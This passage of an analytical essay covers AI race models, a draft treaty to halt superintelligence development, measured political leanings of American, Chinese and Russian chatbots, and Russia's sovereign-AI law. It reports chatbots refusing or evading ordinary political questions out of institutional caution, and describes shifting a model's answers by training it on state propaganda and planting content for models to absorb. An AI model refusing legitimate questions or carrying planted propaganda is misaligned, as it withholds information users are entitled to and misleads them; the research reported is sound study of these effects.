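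The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, that one winner takes everything, and that the teams are equally hostile and cannot make a deal, so these numbers are not forecasts. In reality, some precautions also make a product more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to its rival's success. In the two-team example, this would make no further difference, because the trailing team cannot take fewer than no precautions and the leader can always choose a safety level of D without losing.

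The model also counts against the hope that several centres of power would restrain AI. If the teams' capabilities are public and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The risk is higher with five because the best two are usually closer together. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the two-team figure to 42 per cent. More teams can make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

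Knowing the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. This seems to count against inspections, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because rivals who can only compete use information to decide when to gamble, while rivals who are trying to hold back need it to see that the other side is doing the same.

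People in a laboratory behave somewhat as the model suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants who chose unsafe development progressed faster and immediately earned more money, but increased their own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The size of the risk affected participants' choices, as did their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Participants endangered only themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence of how governments would treat a risk to everyone.

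### Enmity and the size of the lead

People who want a lead for the democracies and people who want to end the race can both cite this model. In it, the leader can be more careful if its lead (D) is bigger, as Aschenbrenner argued, or if enmity (e) is lower. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

But a strategy that increases both the lead and the enmity may not improve safety. Suppose the United States doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but does so by announcing a struggle for survival that doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety stays at 0.5. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win support for a lead by describing the other side's victory as the end of freedom or civilization.

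Dugin believes that liberalism's victory would abolish the human being, which puts his enmity at about 1. Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, so his enmity must be close to that. If either man is right about the stakes, his enmity is reasonable, and telling him to be friendlier won't change it. Still, extinction is arguably worse than any government. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe how the physicist Arthur Compton considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind, which puts his enmity even towards Nazi Germany below 1.

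### Would a rational state race?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the view of racing advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if this view is right, racing is extremely dangerous.

Like Aschenbrenner, they expect rivals to be tempted to attack the project before it is finished. The leader could escape this danger if its rivals had not noticed what AI could do, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, although even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave the spare time for safety that Aschenbrenner and Amodei are counting on.

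Even if the leader avoids war, it still has to control the AI. Only a very sudden jump in ability would produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could match slow progress or interrupt it. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to check that methods of control still work. If the leader keeps control, the few people in charge may no longer have to answer to voters, as Amodei also fears. They will have built the AI quickly and in secret, which makes democratic oversight harder to establish.

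Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

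With these payoffs, a government that thinks the other side will hold back with probability p can expect an average of 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. At that threshold, inspectors could miss a great deal and still give the government enough confidence to hold back.

The argument is weakest where it values a lone victory at only 2, which Katzke and Futerman justify by the risk of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If winning alone were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, racing would always be better and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Aschenbrenner would certainly choose a number higher than 2, so the two sides disagree more about how good victory would be than about the logic.

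Other researchers also think that self-interest favours restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman admit, though, that danger alone won't stop a frightened government. In their example, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if America holds back. If American leaders think both outcomes equally terrible, they will build it. To change their minds, someone would have to convince them that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent.

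### A race that people talk themselves into

That 20 per cent figure is a belief about another government's plans, and the people who supply such beliefs may have something to gain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Armstrong and colleagues thanked for discussions of their model, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to AGI is partly a story told by those who profit from it. The belief that China is about to win could help an AI company argue for fewer rules and more power stations, or a general argue for a larger budget. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, also traces the interests behind the race. She rejects the idea that AI simply happens to people, since people decide what to build.

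Such a story can come true because people believe it. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, an American government that sees a 30 per cent chance of Chinese restraint should hold back. If lobbyists persuade it that 5 per cent is more realistic, it should race. China will then notice the new data centres and lose confidence too, and the lobbyists will seem to have been right, even if nobody lied. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. If enough people reason this way, the race will indeed happen without any one of them.

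Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was ahead, but the country still went on to build about a thousand new missiles. The Soviet Union then built even more, partly in response.

Nvidia would profit from talk of a race with China whether or not one existed, so its motive doesn't show that the talk is false. It is more useful to ask whether people mean a race to spread the use of AI or a race to build superintelligence. China's targets for 2030 concern how widely people use AI, and a government could meet them with ordinary models in factories and hospitals. It can compete hard in that market without trying to build a superintelligence. Evidence of the first race is therefore weak evidence of the second, although a nervous rival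 may mistake one for the other.

### A treaty to stop the race

Researchers have drafted treaties that would let each side check what the other is doing. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt, based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a much more detailed one in November 2025. They think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so their treaty would stop countries from developing it, possibly for decades.

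They set limits on training according to the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code and data for review and get approval before starting.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Some developers had already used more computation than the upper limit would allow. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

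To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft would give each country 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it had declared to an international technical body. Private companies could still own the chips. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because few companies make the processors or the machines that produce them.

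On-site inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched, and require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so slow cables would allow a chatbot service to run but prevent anyone from training its successor on those chips. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to turn it off.

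The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues use estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a developer working at the treaty's limit could achieve what once took 81 times as much computing. The treaty therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

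### What each state would give up

An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its two initial members. They could add others, but either could veto a decision. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present for every training run in the middle range and approve it in writing. A French company such as Mistral could spend a year preparing a model in Paris and then lose permission to train it because an official from Beijing objected.

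The United States would give up its lead and admit Chinese inspectors to its most valuable data centres, and China would have to admit American inspectors to its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Under it, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Utah and Americans watched those of one in Votkinsk. They could weigh trucks and sometimes X-ray them, but not enter the plants. Inspectors of AI data centres would have to go inside, although the draft would allow less physical access at military sites.

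Smaller states would have less to lose under this treaty but almost no say in it. Togo has no frontier laboratory, and joining would let it buy chips that non-members could not. But Togo has one vote in WAICO, the same as China, while under this treaty the United States and China could amend the text for everyone. China once objected to a similarly unequal arrangement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their bombs. It condemned that treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992.

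Each country could leave with a year's notice "in exercising its national sovereignty", but it would first have to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or ship them abroad. Other members could take "protective actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, and could also be used against countries that never joined. The treaty makes force a last resort and forbids conquest or regime change, but the council would review an attack only after a member had decided to carry it out. Smaller states would have reason to worry about who judges the evidence, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

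### Cheating and weak inspections

Aschenbrenner objects to any treaty because he thinks a secret project might win everything. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. Intelligence services can find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

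At the speed the draft treaty assumes, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the banned level in about 12 days, but a training run a hundred times larger than that level would take them more than three years. Cheating on that scale might be tolerable if AI methods stopped improving, but if researchers kept improving them in secret, a small cluster would become more dangerous every year. The treaty therefore depends heavily on its ban on research, which is also the hardest part to check because a few people with ordinary computers might break it.

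The draft's rules for surprise inspections have a more basic weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously to inspect it. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own soil. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and would probably treat the other's veto as an admission of guilt. Negotiators could remove the veto, but countries would then give up more sovereignty.

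Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help an enemy. The conflict is worst for technologies with both civilian and military uses, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on AI in general to fail. They are hopeful about a narrower treaty covering only the enormous projects that might produce superintelligence.

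Scher and colleagues propose a treaty much closer to the general one. Their limit is below the size of many models already in commercial use, and they would monitor computing clusters that a university department might own. They choose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. Both positions are reasonable, but the limit that is safest for humanity may be too intrusive for governments to accept.

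A treaty between two countries would also not bind the rest of the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes could not build a frontier model, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up with them in a couple of years.

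### A world authority with two members

Dugin, or an American who shares Peter Thiel's fear of global tyranny, may consider the treaty worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. It would create an international body that tracked the location of the world's important chips, decided what scientists could study and could recommend an attack on a country that disobeyed. Bostrom would not call it a singleton, because the United States and China would each keep their own army and a veto, but the other 191 members of the United Nations might see little practical difference.

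Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is more dangerous. They estimate that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. A treaty body would count chips and interview researchers, but would have no superintelligence of its own. They propose giving it narrow powers and making its work transparent. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, the world would have given up a good deal of freedom and useful research to prevent a danger that was not imminent.

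They also mention an optional safeguard to discourage the United States or China from leaving. Each could install a switch in the other's data centres that would permanently shut those centres down. This would be the kind of foreign button Putin warned about. It might be stabilising between two equals, since each could retaliate, but Russia would have no such switch unless Washington and Beijing gave it a seat on the council. A Russian who feared one permanent political order would still have a reason to sign, because nobody would be allowed to build the machine that could impose it. But he would have to let the Americans and the Chinese decide when the ban should end.

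## Do AI models carry the politics of the country that makes them?

People would keep asking existing models about Taiwan, Crimea and abortion even if governments ended the race. The sovereigntist claim assumes that Western models' answers to such questions carry liberal values. Several teams have compared American, Chinese and Russian models and found clear differences, but a model's country of origin explains only part of them.

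### Where a model's leanings come from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. If most of what it reads about a war takes one side, its answers will tend to lean that way. The mix of sources varies by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, so a model that learns Uyghur from the web learns much of it from governments.

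Developers then have human raters compare the model's answers and pick the better ones, and they train the model to give more answers like those. Raters in Ohio and Moscow may prefer different answers about Crimea, so two models first trained on the same text can end up answering differently. Some companies also write down principles and have the model revise its own drafts to fit them.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks each question or answer and gives a stock reply in place of anything forbidden. According to Res Publica, a Lithuanian site with a strong anti-Kremlin line, Yandex's assistant Alice tells users that there are topics on which it may be mistaken and that it is better to stay silent. An engineer can remove a filter in an afternoon, but it is much harder to undo what a model has learned from billions of pages. China's content rules push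 developers to use all of these methods, so a censored answer doesn't by itself show whether the censorship is in a filter or in the model.

### How 19 models described 3,991 people

The best-known comparison, from Ghent University, is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They didn't ask models directly for their opinions because small changes in the wording of a questionnaire can change a model's answers.

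They did this with 19 models and 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. They also tagged the figures using 61 political labels, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, to see which causes each model favoured.

Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Russian models rated anti-imperialists, Marxists and supporters of nationalisation more favourably. Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

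When Buyl and colleagues looked for the main ways the ratings varied, they found that one scale, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation between models and languages. A second scale, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for another 11.3 per cent.

This is much better evidence for the first proposition than Dugin offers, but it doesn't show a world divided into civilizations. The language of the question also mattered. Models were more favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union when they answered in Russian, for example. Models from the same country also differed widely. In the United States, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic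 self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model was relatively favourable to disadvantaged groups and the West, while Baidu's was relatively favourable to central planning, China and Russia.

Buyl and colleagues did not investigate what caused the differences, because most developers reveal too little about how they train their models. Their sample also has too many Westerners and too few Africans. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*), but the models it tested date from 2024 and their makers have replaced them.

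*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of people in 107 countries and territories. It used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as the importance of God, trust in other people and whether abortion is justifiable. All five models came closest to people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. So the OpenAI models had something like a home culture, but a study of one company's products can't show whether a Chinese model trained on much the same web pages would have had a different one.

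### American models that learn from Chinese newspapers

A government can also influence models that it neither builds nor regulates. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this happens with Chinese propaganda. They collected newspaper articles that the Communist Party's propaganda officials had scripted and news from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Then they searched for the same long runs of words in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

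They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the subject. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked the *People's Daily* would still take in most of the text that censors had approved.

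Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving extra training to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. The original answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the retrained model answered no and referred to "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. State scripting therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the kinder view of China one might expect in Chinese writing generally.

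Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. On their companion website, they report that nine people compared answers to the same questions about China without knowing which language each answer was originally in, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models gave more favourable answers about governments with less media freedom when answering in the local language.

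The commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024, and some used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the main tests on current models. Every model he tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers about the government tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89, close to the strongest possible value of −1. The newer models were also much better at completing distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, presumably because larger models memorise more.

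None of these results alone proves that propaganda is responsible, as Waight and colleagues admit. People in unfree countries may write more kindly about their governments for other reasons, including fear. But the training experiment shows that propaganda can have this effect, and the other results are what one would expect if it often did.

This complicates Putin's complaint that Western models cancel Russian culture. Waight and colleagues found the same difference between languages in questions about Russia. The difference extends to the sources that AI systems recommend. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), a study of seven AI systems, found 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media for questions in Russian as for questions in English. Moscow may also be influencing Western models deliberately. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, a hostile account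 of Russian AI policy, describes a network of websites that publishes thousands of items a day for these models to absorb.

A Russian could still find ChatGPT's answers too Western. Baysha and Trofimov (2026) analysed a report ChatGPT wrote on the conflict in Ukraine, to show how a model trained on Western media can repeat Western definitions of a problem. One report is weak evidence, but it doesn't contradict the larger studies, which compare answers in different languages. An answer can be more favourable to the Russian government in Russian than in English and still be closer to the US government's view than to Russia's.

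### What Chinese and Russian models refuse to say

Refusals are easier to count than political sympathies. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) reused the Ghent collection and examined 156,486 answers by 14 models about 2,371 political figures. They counted refusals and looked for silent omissions, such as a description of Stalin that leaves out mass killing.

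The models refused in only 3.3 per cent of cases, but some refused more often about figures from their own country. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. They often used an identical stock sentence, which suggests a filter. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. DeepSeek declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them.

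American models refused too. With the safety filters that ordinary users get, Gemini often refused in every language, and it refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google and Sber were both most cautious about politics in their own countries, though Google's engineers did not risk prison if their model gave a wrong answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 both refused political requests with hardly any harmful intent. Counting refusals alone would therefore make a company's caution look like state censorship.

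The models are easier to tell apart by what they say when they do answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and all six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 scored five out of ten in Chinese and six in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both. R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately. The test is small, and Beijing would dispute what counts as a correct answer, but an American and a Chinese user would have learned different things about Taiwan.

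The difference can be much smaller on less direct questions. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked models to judge how acceptable conduct was in morally ambiguous situations. DeepSeek was stricter than four Western models when the questions were in Mandarin and the situations involved institutions. If you picked one of its ratings and one of theirs at random, DeepSeek's would be stricter about 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. No difference would give 50 per cent.

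Some of DeepSeek's politics also seem to depend on who runs the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several models. DeepSeek R1's answers differed from those of the mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories, but the version Amazon hosts did not differ in this way. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, both versions answered much like the Western models. R1's distinctively Chinese answers were apparently limited to Chinese subjects such as Taiwan.

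Newer Chinese models have not become more neutral about China. In Messing's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Messing used an AI model as the judge, so the exact ranking may reflect that model's bias. But DeepSeek's English answers also contained recognisable Chinese government phrases, such as "whole-process people's democracy".

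### Medvedev and the "cowardly" chatbot

Russian officials have complained for years about Russian AI models, which suggests that a country's AI does not simply carry its government's politics. Ukraine Crisis Media Center says that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, and Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential human rights council, accused these models of "liberal" bias and a lack of patriotism. But it quotes neither man saying so, and their known remarks from May 2024 were rather different.

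Medvedev was angry because Yandex's chatbot would not answer some of his questions. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* reports that the chatbot would not tell him when the United States had passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, or where to find a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. It gave the distance from Kyiv to the Russian city of Belgorod as 429 kilometres, then refused to repeat it. Medvedev called the chatbot a terrible coward and said its failures gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as foreign agents, a legal label Russia uses against government critics.

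Fadeyev complained, more surprisingly, that Russian chatbots refused to answer when he asked about the status of Donetsk and Luhansk and about the massacre of civilians in Bucha. ChatGPT did answer. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024), he had expected harsh propaganda from it but found one side's opinion followed by the other's. Igor Ashmanov, a member of his council, thought this was no improvement. He said a child should not hear that one source blames the Russians for Bucha and another calls it a fake, but "should have one answer."

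Alexander Kraynov, who ran AI development at Yandex, explained that a bad answer would probably have got the chatbot banned. So the state's own censorship had produced the evasions that Medvedev and other officials were complaining about. A model that repeated the government's position on Bucha could embarrass Yandex if it got a detail wrong, and one that presented both sides could put its makers in court, so the safest choice was not to answer.

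Yandex doesn't seem to have changed much in response. YandexGPT 4 Lite, the version that Noels and colleagues tested, came out that autumn and still refused far more often in Russian than most of its rivals.

Sber reacted much faster in a case that did concern liberal content. In August 2025 pro-war commentators discovered that GigaChat, when asked for objective Russian media, recommended outlets that the state had banned or labelled foreign agents. It praised Meduza, an independent news site in exile, for its "commitment to providing facts without bias". Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* (2025) reports that journalists at The Bell published similar results, and a day later found GigaChat recommending the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead and no longer calling its choices independent.

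GigaChat had probably learned its first answer from the Russian-language internet, where many people admire Meduza. If so, the answer that embarrassed the Kremlin came from other Russians, and more independence from Californian companies would not have prevented it. A sovereign model trained on a country's own writing will reflect that country's political disagreements unless somebody removes one side.

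Russian officials now say openly that they want AI models to carry their country's politics. In March 2026 Boris Rapoport, an official in Putin's administration, told political consultants that states should build elements of ideology into their AI. He gave the example of DeepSeek, which he said cannot criticise the communist system, Kommersant reported. A law passed that summer requires developers seeking official status for a model to show that it respects traditional values. In August Medvedev accused the largest Western AI firms of carrying out their governments' policies and being hostile to Russia, according to RIA Novosti.

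### Leanings or a civilizational identity?

This evidence supports the modest claim that models have measurable political leanings, which differ with their origin and the language of the question. Putin's argument for Russian models depends on little more than that. Dugin's argument that AI is a colonial network rests on his much stronger claim that a model has a civilizational identity that survives translation, new data and a change of owner.

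If he were right, telling a model to answer as someone from another culture should make little difference to its values. But when Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 and its two successors to answer like a person from a particular country, their answers came closer to real survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. The instruction didn't help for the rest. Prompting can therefore shift a model's values a good deal, but it doesn't make the model represent every country accurately.

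Dugin could dismiss this as acting that leaves the underlying model unchanged, and GigaChat's quick correction may have changed only what it was allowed to recommend. The experiment with Llama 2 is harder to dismiss, because extra training changed the model itself. Waight and colleagues found that training it on 6,400 Chinese articles, a tiny amount by industry standards, also changed its answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing systems. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, and a larger model might need more training, but the result gives no sign of a Western core that resists new material.

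The similarity between models fits Dugin's view better. DeepSeek and its American rivals answered questions about American politics in much the same way, and Lukin and Korol found the same thinkers in GigaChat and GPT-4o. Dugin would say that all these developers have borrowed a Western mind. A simpler explanation is that they trained their models on many of the same web pages. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* also reports that leading Russian models draw on Western and Chinese ones in their training. If shared training text explains the similarity, changing that text should change the model, as it did with Llama 2, whereas Dugin's explanation implies that the model should remain Western.

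The Orthodox businessman Konstantin Malofeev has proposed something close to the necessary experiment. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, he wants a Russian AI trained on Dostoevsky, Dugin and the *Domostroi*, a sixteenth-century guide to running a pious household. But Dostoevsky left only a few million words, and developers train large models on trillions, so Malofeev would have to start with a general model and train it further on his books. Dugin's theory says this kind of adaptation cannot work.

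Dugin's best reply is that these studies measure opinions, while he is talking about the form of thought underneath them. A typical chatbot sets out several points of view and leaves the individual to decide. One could fairly call that a liberal way of answering, even when the content is conservative, and Ashmanov objected to it. But developers chose this way of answering. They could train a model to give a child one answer about Bucha, and Chinese models already give one answer about Taiwan.

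Dugin doesn't trace AI back as far as its mathematics, which isn't purely Western. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted how often vowels and consonants followed each other in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Language models are still based on predicting the next symbol from those before it.

The models' ordinary leanings can still do harm even if we reject Dugin's thesis. If one American company supplied most of the world's chatbots, people everywhere could slowly come to treat its raters' preferences as common sense. Buyl and colleagues worry about this and suggest that governments may want to support local models and prevent monopolies. Noels and colleagues also recommend a wider variety of models from different regions.

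Russia and China could quote both papers with approval, but they would be defending variety between countries, whereas the Ghent researchers want people to have many models to choose from. If each state approved its own models and blocked the rest, the world's models would express many political views, but each citizen might hear only one. Fadeyev could compare a Russian chatbot with ChatGPT because he had access to both.

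## Can a country build advanced AI without depending on its rivals?

The second step of the sovereigntist claim is that a state can escape foreign values by building its own AI. Whether it can depends largely on what counts as its own. Sber could change GigaChat's answer about Meduza within a day because it controls the model, but it has much less control over its supply of chips, which come from abroad. A government needs little more than a cooperative company to decide what a chatbot says about Ukraine, but to have a much better chatbot next year, it also needs thousands of processors that rival governments may not let it buy.

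### Six layers

AI depends on six layers of resources, and different people control each of them:

| Layer | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most of the best ones in California. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory. Huawei leads the Chinese alternatives. |
| Data centres and power | The country where they stand can regulate them, but American companies own most of the largest. |
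| Training data | Anyone can collect public web text, much of it in English. Governments and companies hold archives, medical records and other private data. |
| Models | American companies keep their best models on their own servers. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight ones. |
| Skilled people | They control themselves, and can emigrate. |
| Applications | Local companies often do well here because they know the language, the customers and the law. |

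No country, not even the United States, controls everything needed to build advanced AI. It is therefore more useful to ask what a country could still do if its foreign suppliers left than whether it is completely independent. It could probably keep running a model it already had, since that takes some chips, electricity and a few engineers. Training a better model takes far more chips. Making replacement chips takes a semiconductor industry, and building one is much harder than running or training a model.

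### What Russia's AI law requires

Putin signed Russia's first federal law on AI on 26 July 2026. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, and developers' main obligations begin on 1 March 2027, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm sl.legal. The law covers models with about a billion or more parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. That threshold is low, since a model of that size can run on a phone and Sber's largest has more than 700 billion.

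The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". A sovereign model must be Russian from the start. A Russian company must control it at every stage and be able to reproduce its entire development, including its initial parameters and training. A national model can include foreign components, even a complete foreign model, if their owners have published them under an open licence, but the Russian developer must still control the model's essential characteristics.

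Models in both categories must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. They must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In return, developers get priority for state support and access to government data, and can train on copyrighted works without asking permission. The government can also reserve parts of the economy for approved models. Interfax reported that systems already in use when this rule takes effect can stay until September 2032, as long as they keep their data in Russia.

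The first draft was much stricter and would have required developers to train both kinds of model only on Russian data and employ only Russian citizens to build them. Rosneft, the state oil company, objected that nobody could build AI without the rest of the world's technology. *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (UNITED24 Media, 2026), citing The Moscow Times, reports that Rosneft said Russia lacked both the computing power and the Russian-language data, and asked for permission to use sources such as Wikipedia. Igor Sechin, who runs Rosneft, is a close ally of Putin, so this was not opposition from liberals. The Association of European Businesses objected to the values, pointing out that "the priority of the spiritual over the material" is not a legal category.

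The Russian government kept its AI bill's requirements on values but dropped others. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the revised version removed the requirements for Russian data and Russian staff, and included no power to ban foreign models outright. Experts had warned that a ban would shut down working Russian products built on DeepSeek and other foreign models.

Under draft rules published on 27 November 2026, the developer would let the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences query its model without limit. If the institute approved, the Ministry of Digital Development would consult the security agencies, and a government commission would then decide, Interfax reported. The rules would also require each computing cluster used for a national model to reach at least 1 exaflop, or a quintillion operations a second, according to Kommersant's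 *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*. The minimum for a sovereign model would be 4 exaflops.

The ministry expects the paperwork to cost 498 million roubles over six years, or less than $5,000 for each of the 1,490 developers it says might be affected. The computing power would cost far more. At the precision usual for training, 4 exaflops takes about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $125 million in 2025 if Nvidia had been allowed to sell them to Russia.

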